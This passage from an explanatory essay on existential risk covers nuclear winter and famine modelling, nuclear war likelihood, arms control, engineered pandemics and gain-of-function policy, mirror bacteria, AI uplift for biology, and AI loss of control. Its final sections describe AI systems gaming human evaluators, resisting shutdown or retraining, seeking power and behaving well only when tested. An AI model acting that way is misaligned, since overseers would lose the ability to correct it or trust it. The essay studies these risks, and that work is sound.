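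Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, and was too short. It also omitted the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues tested a range of fuel loads and defended the wind speed and the short run, but agreed that cloud heating needed more research. They accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, in which many fires merge and the rising air pulls in wind from all sides. They think a firestorm is unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, which are mostly concrete.

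Even if they are right about those cities, thousands of larger bombs might still cause firestorms in Russia, Europe or the United States. Suspicion about motives does little to settle the dispute because it applies to both sides. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and some critics accuse nuclear-winter researchers of antinuclear bias. The National Academies did not choose between the groups, but recommended that different teams run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming. Scientists remained divided after the review appeared (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided*).

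Researchers disagree less about what soot would do once it reached the stratosphere. In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) simulated 150 million tonnes of soot entering the upper atmosphere in one climate model and compared the result with an older experiment in another. In both, the Earth's surface cooled by more than 8°C on average, whereas during the last ice age it was about 5°C colder than today. However, both models could be wrong in the same way, and the National Academies warn that many climate models treat soot particles too simply.

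### From failed harvests to famine

The best-known estimate of deaths comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts with the Los Alamos findings. They used a climate model to estimate how six amounts of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight across the globe. They fed these changes into a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. A separate fishery model used sea temperature and plankton growth to estimate how many fish people could catch. The researchers then combined the results with national figures on what people eat and how much grain goes to animals.

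To estimate deaths, the researchers assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as it can, and the others get nothing. The final column of the table shows how many people get nothing by the end of the second year, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The last row is for a war between the United States, its allies and Russia, and the others are for wars between India and Pakistan.

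| Soot (million tonnes) | Bombs on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

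Xia and colleagues are usually quoted as finding that more than 2 billion people could die after an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion after a US–Russia war. Both figures come from severe scenarios. An India–Pakistan war with 250 bombs leaves 2.1 billion people without food if each bomb yields 100 kilotons, but fewer than 1 billion if each yields 15 kilotons. A war with 500 bombs would take more than the two countries together are thought to own. The US–Russia scenario puts 4,400 bombs on cities, more than twice as many as in the largest exchange that the National Academies suggest modelling. The 5 billion figure is therefore better read as a bad case than as a central estimate. All the figures would fall if the Los Alamos team were right about soot.

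Even the smallest of these wars would cut crop calories by 7% over the first five years, more than any drop since records began in 1961. The cut would be up to 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot and about 90% with 150 million. With up to 47 million tonnes, the number of deaths would depend heavily on how food was shared. There would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and divided the food equally around the world. Governments seem unlikely to manage this just after a nuclear war, but doing part of it could still save many lives.

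The model omits some changes that would make the famine less severe. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and people might eat seaweed or food grown without sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case, though it treats the state of industry and trade after the war as a major uncertainty. The model also omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser, fallout, and extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, all of which would make the famine worse.

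### Why most researchers do not expect extinction

In the worst of these scenarios, about 1.4 billion people would still have food, although the bombs would already have killed some of them. Australia does comparatively well because it would rely heavily on wheat, and in the model its wheat yields fall only slightly or even rise. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. For 1.4 billion people to fall below that number, some further disaster would have to kill all but about four in every million.

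Scouras sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He points out that fears of nuclear extinction have changed over time. After physicists dismissed the idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, people worried about fallout. In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, some of the last people alive wait in Melbourne for the fallout to reach them. Scientists later found that fallout is limited in area and duration, and people came to fear damage to the ozone layer and then nuclear winter. Scouras suspects that some campaigners and scientists talk of extinction because they expect it to help the case for disarmament. ÓhÉigeartaigh is more cautious, but also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

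Scouras is more certain than his evidence allows. In the same article he calls knowledge of nuclear effects "woefully inadequate" for a full assessment, and says that analysts can only set a lower bound on the damage. A lower bound cannot rule out extinction. Still, extinction would require several things to go wrong together. The cold would have to ruin harvests in the Southern Hemisphere as well, or last much longer than the decade or so that models predict. The National Academies mention a possible route to lasting ice-age conditions, in which spreading ice reflects more sunlight. Survivors everywhere, including on remote islands, would also have to be unable to survive on fish, hardy crops and stored food. Fallout, ultraviolet light, epidemics or biological weapons released in the same war would make that more likely. The combination seems very improbable, but nobody has modelled it.

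Scouras denies that nuclear war is an existential risk, but he uses the term only for threats to human survival, whereas Bostrom also uses it for a permanent collapse of civilisation. Scouras accepts that a war could set civilisation back by centuries. The famine simulations cover only about fifteen years, so they cannot show whether survivors would rebuild. There is a good case that nuclear war would not kill everyone, but much less evidence on whether a collapse would be permanent.

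### How likely is a nuclear war?

Experts disagree about the likelihood of a nuclear attack even more than about soot. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0 to 100%. The most common range was 1–9%, which only 18 people chose, and a second peak appeared at 50–59%. Scouras notes that individual estimates also cluster at 1% and 50%, which suggests that people use 1% to mean "unlikely" and 50% to mean they don't know.

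Estimates by people who lived through the same crisis can differ just as widely. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at up to one in 100. When they made these estimates, neither knew that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

According to Scouras's table, Martin Hellman estimated a 0.2% to 1% chance per year that a future crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear use. (The text beside the table gives the upper figure as 0.1%, presumably a misprint, since that is below the lower figure.) *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. Over a century, a 0.2% annual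 chance compounds to 18%, and a 1% annual chance makes war more likely than not.

The absence of another nuclear war since 1945 does not show whether the annual risk is closer to 1% or 0.2%. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 44% at 1% and 85% at 0.2%, so the outcome would not be surprising at either rate. The record does count against some higher estimates. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated a 20% annual chance that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb in a US or European city. If that had been right and stayed constant, the chance of no such attack by 2026 would have been about 1.4%.

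War could also begin by mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so his superiors might still have prevented a war if he had believed the warning. But they would have had only minutes to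 decide, and relations were unusually bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before.

### AI in warning and command

Better software might have recognised the sunlight in 1983. AI could also give leaders more time by combining data from many sensors faster than people can. But fewer false alarms would not necessarily make an accidental war less likely, because that also depends on how people respond to the false alarms that remain:

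annual risk = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1 in 1,000 chance that leaders launch because of it. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10,000 a year. Now suppose an AI system reduces false alarms to one every fifty years, but its good record leads officers to trust it, and the chance of a launch after a false alarm rises to 1 in 100. The risk has doubled to 2 in 10,000 a year. Psychologists call this kind of misplaced trust automation bias, and it would be especially dangerous here because there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack to train or test the system on. Developers would have to rely on simulations, which might leave out whatever causes the next false alarm, just as the designers of the Soviet satellites failed to allow for sunlight on clouds.

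In 1979 and 1983, people could check one source of information against another. An AI system that interpreted both the satellite and radar data would weaken that check, as the shared software does in the earlier fault tree.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not cover the information those people receive. A president who has six minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system has selected is formally in control, but has little means of disagreeing. AI could also raise the risk of war without being part of the command system. For example, it might help one country find another's missile submarines, which would give the country that owns them a stronger incentive to fire first.

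### Arsenals without a treaty

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a total of about 12,500, including retired warheads. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 usable warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and now has more than 600. Analysts expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030.

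New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Actual deployed totals could be higher because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) explains that much of the treaty had already stopped working. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. He later offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. Russia wants any wider deal to cover Britain and France. Russia and the United States did agree to restore the high-level military contact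 they had suspended in 2021.

Each side has more than 2,000 warheads in reserve and could load some of them onto existing missiles. In Xia and colleagues' model, 250 bombs of 100 kilotons each are enough to leave 2 billion people without food, so the loss of the limits probably affects the chance of war more than the size of the famine. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each government has to guess what the other is building and is likely to plan for the worst. Smaller arsenals are not necessarily safer, though. Scouras warns that deep cuts could make war less destructive but more likely if leaders came to fear it less, and nobody has good evidence on how large that effect would be.

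By late September 2026 the United States and Russia had still not begun talks on a replacement. The Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, but their negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva for months. Two years later the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

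## Could an engineered organism end humanity?

Most people live too far from any likely nuclear target for an explosion to kill them, but an infectious disease can travel wherever people do. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that disease has caused the largest death tolls in history. Smallpox may have killed 500 million people in the twentieth century alone, about ten times as many as the 1918 influenza. No pandemic has come close to killing everyone, for reasons biologists understand fairly well. The danger from an engineered organism depends on whether engineering could overcome the limits that have kept natural pandemics from doing so.

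### Why natural diseases leave survivors

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. A germ that kills people within days gives them little time to infect anyone else, so natural selection often favours strains that leave their hosts well enough to mix with others. But smallpox spread for centuries while killing about three in ten people who caught it.

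People also differ genetically, so some usually resist an infection that kills their neighbours. Others live in remote places, and governments can close borders once they know of an outbreak. In 1918 American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no deaths from influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

The heaviest losses on record happened in the Americas, where European colonists brought several diseases at once to people who had no immunity. Epidemics killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, and the Western Abenaki of New England lost 98%. A 98% loss worldwide would still leave about 164 million people. The 2022 forecasting tournament set the extinction threshold at a population below 5,000, which would mean fewer than one survivor in every 1.6 million people. Other species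 provide few precedents. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and the only mammal that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention is a rat from Christmas Island.

Every property that a disease would need to cause human extinction exists somewhere in nature. Rabies kills almost everyone who falls ill with it, but people hardly ever pass it on. The 1918 influenza reached almost every community in the world, but most people who caught it survived. Natural selection is unlikely to combine such extreme lethality and transmissibility, but a weapon designer might try to, and might also try to make the organism resistant to vaccines and drugs. Nobody knows whether one organism could have all these properties. Even if one could, it would start to evolve once released, and milder strains might spread better than the original.

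A pandemic could destroy a civilisation without infecting everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario, in which disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down, and a "stealth" scenario, in which most people catch an infection before anyone falls ill. In either case, humanity would go extinct only if the survivors also failed to support themselves. As with nuclear winter, there is little evidence on how likely that is.

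### Sverdlovsk and the 1977 influenza

On 2 April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. That year, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson investigated and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The plant belonged to a secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union continued after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

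Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself. Influenza does, and in 1977 an H1N1 strain, a type that had disappeared twenty years earlier, appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread worldwide. It mostly made people under about 26 ill, because older people had some immunity from before 1957. Geneticists found it almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so the virus should have changed far more if it had been circulating in people or animals since then, and the likeliest explanation is that it had been stored in a freezer.

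No one knows how the 1977 influenza virus got out. A laboratory worker may have caught it, or researchers may have given volunteers a live virus while testing a vaccine. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that their laboratories were the source. In a 2015 review, Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued that a vaccine trial was a plausible alternative to a laboratory accident, which would make the episode a poorer guide to the safety of modern laboratories. Either way, people probably restarted the spread of a virus that had died out, although the pandemic was mild.

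Smaller escapes are "not uncommon", according to a *BMJ* history of laboratory leaks listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They are good evidence that containment fails, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because none of the germs that escaped could have caused it.

### Should scientists make pathogens more dangerous?

In gain-of-function research, scientists deliberately alter germs in ways that make them more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. The work became controversial in 2011, when two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Critics fear that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

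The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2015 that accidents in this kind of research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global pandemic. It estimated that an escaped influenza virus, even an unaltered one, could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying the low figures gives an average of 80 deaths a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 80,000. Supporters would have to show that the research saves more lives than that, which is hard because nobody can observe the pandemic that would have happened without the research. The risk is also hard for critics to estimate, as the ten-million-fold gap between Fouchier's estimate and that of Lipsitch and Inglesby showed.

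The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and began approving projects case by case in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much stricter approach. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home and abroad. To count as dangerous, research must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture.

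Proposals that might meet this definition but do not clearly do so go to a new independent review body, which must be satisfied that the work will not meet it. A scientist whose funded project does meet the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the ban will hamper the response to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*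 reports that the society's strategy chief would rather fund safer facilities and better training. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also warn of weaker preparation for new diseases. The policy's second condition refers to "significant negative societal consequences", against which potential benefits for vaccines and treatments are to be weighed. How much useful work the ban stops will depend largely on how the reviewers read that phrase.

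Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy that day and did not mention any guidance. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. In August, NIH (2026) also proposed extending its laboratory safety guidelines, which are nearly fifty years old and deal with genetic engineering, to all biohazards.

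The ban does not yet cover privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that about a quarter of the world's relevant research takes place there. If so, a complete US halt would leave three-quarters of the risk, or more if some of the work moved abroad.

### How likely is extinction?

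Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the chance of extinction in three ways and warned that all three estimates were rough. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median estimates were a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

For their second estimate, they doubled Gryphon's figures for accidents to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The final estimate is proportional to that guess, so careful accident figures do little to make it reliable.

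The third method extrapolated from past terrorism and war. In both, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law, which means that the chance of an event killing more than N people falls in proportion to a fixed power of N:

P(more than N deaths) = N^(−a)

For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the exponent a is about 0.5, so about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would cause extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, a is about 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars this deadly, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an annual risk of 0.5 in a million.

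| Method | Chance of extinction in about a century |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Survey, natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Accidents and misuse of pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 0.014% |
| Extrapolation from war | 0.005% |

The survey's figure for engineered pandemics is about 140 times the terrorism estimate and more than 10,000 times the lowest figure in the table. The terrorism estimate is probably too high for the period it draws on. Its power law describes attacks that kill at least one person, and it assumes one such attack a year. But only two of the 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie count between 1972 and 2015 killed anyone, so the assumed rate is about twenty times the recorded one. The estimate could still be too low for the future, because past attackers did not have the biotechnology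 that people may have in 2080. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think progress in biotechnology is the main source of danger, but left it out because they could not quantify it.

Toby Ord gives a far higher estimate, a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. The philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks* that such figures are too high. He explains why many specialists in public health and biosecurity doubt that a pandemic could kill everyone, and concludes that neither Ord's arguments for a high risk nor Millett and Snyder-Beattie's are strong enough to overcome those doubts. He also complains that people who give high estimates have been reluctant to tell him exactly what the threat is.

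Some readers replied that Thorstad had overstated the agreement among specialists, since he cited only a few research groups and one expert panel. Others noted that specialists who call extinction very unlikely often mean in the near future, which is compatible with worrying about the 2080s. The reluctance he complains of is also reasonable, because a detailed account of how to cause extinction might help someone attempt it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the argument. On the public evidence, Thorstad is right that nobody has justified a figure as high as 1 in 30, but this does not show that the true figure is as low as the extrapolations suggest.

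Even a small risk of extinction could be worth a lot of money to reduce. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate that spending $250 billion on health systems, if it cut the risk of extinction by 1%, would save a year of life for at most $1,600. They count everyone who might live over the next 1.6 million years. Thorstad objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations leave out every other danger. If those other risks totalled 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and the benefit would shrink by a factor of about 1,600. Defenders answer that the other risks may fall. Even a one-in-ten chance of surviving the full 1.6 million years would give humanity an expected future of 160,000 years.

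### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of many of these molecules. There are no mirror bacteria, in which every such molecule would be reversed, but a few scientists proposed building one, mostly out of curiosity and for the challenge.

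In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but had given it up. Organisms recognise each other's molecules by shape, as a glove fits only one hand. Immune systems detect bacteria this way, and so do many of the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. It could still find enough food in many places, including inside people, animals and plants, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. If nothing stopped it from multiplying, it could cause lethal infections in a wide range of species and destroy ecosystems.

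Most of the limits that protect people from ordinary pandemics would not apply to mirror bacteria. A germ that depends on its hosts spreads less if it kills them too fast, but a bacterium that could live in soil and water would not need them. Closing borders would do little to stop bacteria carried by wind and wildlife. Remote communities that avoided infection might still lose their crops. If the warnings about mirror life are correct, it is a more plausible route to extinction than any engineered virus.

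The argument could fail at several points. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so the bacterium might grow too slowly to compete. Immune systems might recognise parts of it or adapt to it, and some antibiotics would probably still work, though they would not protect wild plants and animals. No one can test the whole argument without making the organism. Adamala and colleagues thought that making it was at least a decade away and would take major investment. Critics worry that premature restrictions would delay useful chemistry, such as mirror-image drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. The organism itself has few benefits, so little would be lost by not making it, but it is difficult to decide how early in the research to stop.

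Scientists have rarely had the chance to set rules as far in advance as they can for mirror life. Biologists had already begun genetic engineering when they set rules for it at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) reports that other scientists and policymakers endorsed the warning about mirror life during 2025, but had not agreed how to prevent it without obstructing the rest of synthetic biology, or which national and international bodies should be responsible. As a first step, the US policy of July 2026 defined the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research. This bars federal funding for it but does not bind private companies or other governments.

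### Does AI make an attack easier?

AI could help untrained people do what experts can already do, or help experts make something new. There are far more untrained people than experts, and some groups have hoped to kill most of humanity. Besides Aum Shinrikyo, Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention R.I.S.E., which wanted to do this to protect nature. So far such groups have lacked the ability.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards on AI models and screened orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the specialists did not expect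 AI to reach that level before 2030. Yet OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists on such problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The forecasts concern an epidemic tens of thousands of times smaller than extinction, so they provide little evidence about the worst case.

Written tests may also be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best large language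 models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to LLMs multiplying it by 2.6. There were signs of a modest benefit. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though it could not rule out that they had no effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than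 any single LLM.

The trial is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Bad advice was therefore an obstacle as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and newer models that make fewer mistakes might help novices more. No published trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

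People who already have training may gain more. In a 2026 test by Anthropic with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with access to its models and 0.37 with only the internet, though the assessors considered no plan fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own product, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Specialised software is also advancing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that some AI models can now design new, working viruses, and that few safeguards prevent their misuse. The US ban on dangerous research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that informed people still disagree about the danger because no large attack of this kind has happened.

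A design on a computer can do harm only once someone makes it, and most people would have to order the DNA from a company. Companies that screen orders have mainly looked for sequences that resemble those of known threats, so they might miss a dangerous AI-designed sequence that does not. From 13 October 2026, the US standard was due to require companies to detect sequences whose function makes them dangerous. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance. By late November, *Science* was reporting new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to which biosecurity experts gave qualified approval.

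## Could artificial intelligence end humanity?

Someone could deliberately use an AI system to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a pathogen with its help, but AI could also contribute to one that nobody wants. Institutions might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that people could no longer take them back, or a capable system might pursue a goal its makers never intended. Bengio and colleagues (2026) use a similar division in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists their categories as malicious use, systemic risks, and malfunctions such as loss of control.

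### Misuse and gradual hand-over

A government or terrorist group that used AI to kill would still face the limits of whatever weapon it chose, so the reasons for expecting survivors after a nuclear war or a pandemic would still apply. AI might add more to existential risk by making tyranny permanent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and AI systems could replace many of them. A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

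Someone might also set an AI system free on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention malice as a motive, along with the belief that people should have less control over AI. That belief may spread as more users become emotionally attached to chatbots. Nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future system to escape.

Humans could also hand over control to AI gradually, without malice. A bank or ministry might give an AI system more decisions because the system is fast and usually right. The decisions could then become too complex for staff to check, and eventually the institution could not function without the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this "passive" loss of control. There is some evidence for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues cite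 a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

It is much harder to see how losing control of AI would lead to extinction. People might live comfortably under AI systems they could not direct, or those systems might slowly push them aside. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe.

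### Goals that nobody intended

The danger of unintended goals comes from how engineers train modern AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its answers and actions score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The score only approximates what the engineers want, so a system can learn to score well without learning to do what they intended.

Sometimes the score used to train an AI system rewards the wrong behavior. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases the score is right, but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained one system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old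 spot.

An AI system that can make long-term plans may be dangerous. Suppose a company asks one to raise its profits over ten years, and the system has learned to raise the reported figure by any available means. It then has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either could stop it from raising the figure, and a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, which would make the figure easier to raise. Almost any long-term goal gives a system similar reasons to gain power and avoid correction, even if it has no survival instinct or hatred of people. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

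Such a system would also have a reason to behave well while people were watching. If it could tell a test from real use, it could pass the tests and wait. After its release, its opportunities would depend on what people allowed it to do. A customer-service chatbot has few, but a system that can run code, move money and rent computers has many. Even that system would face obstacles. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that new technology takes laboratories and time to develop, that large projects are hard to hide, and that defenders would have AI systems of their own. The result would be a catastrophe only if one system, or many together, overcame these obstacles so completely that people never regained control.

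Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but they cannot anticipate what doctors will do next. A power-seeking AI system might anticipate and resist its makers' attempts to correct it, so their mistake could become harder to fix after they noticed it.

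A popular argument for worrying about AI is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to build and train AI systems.

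### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that can make plans, understand how gaining power would further them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
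|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
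| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

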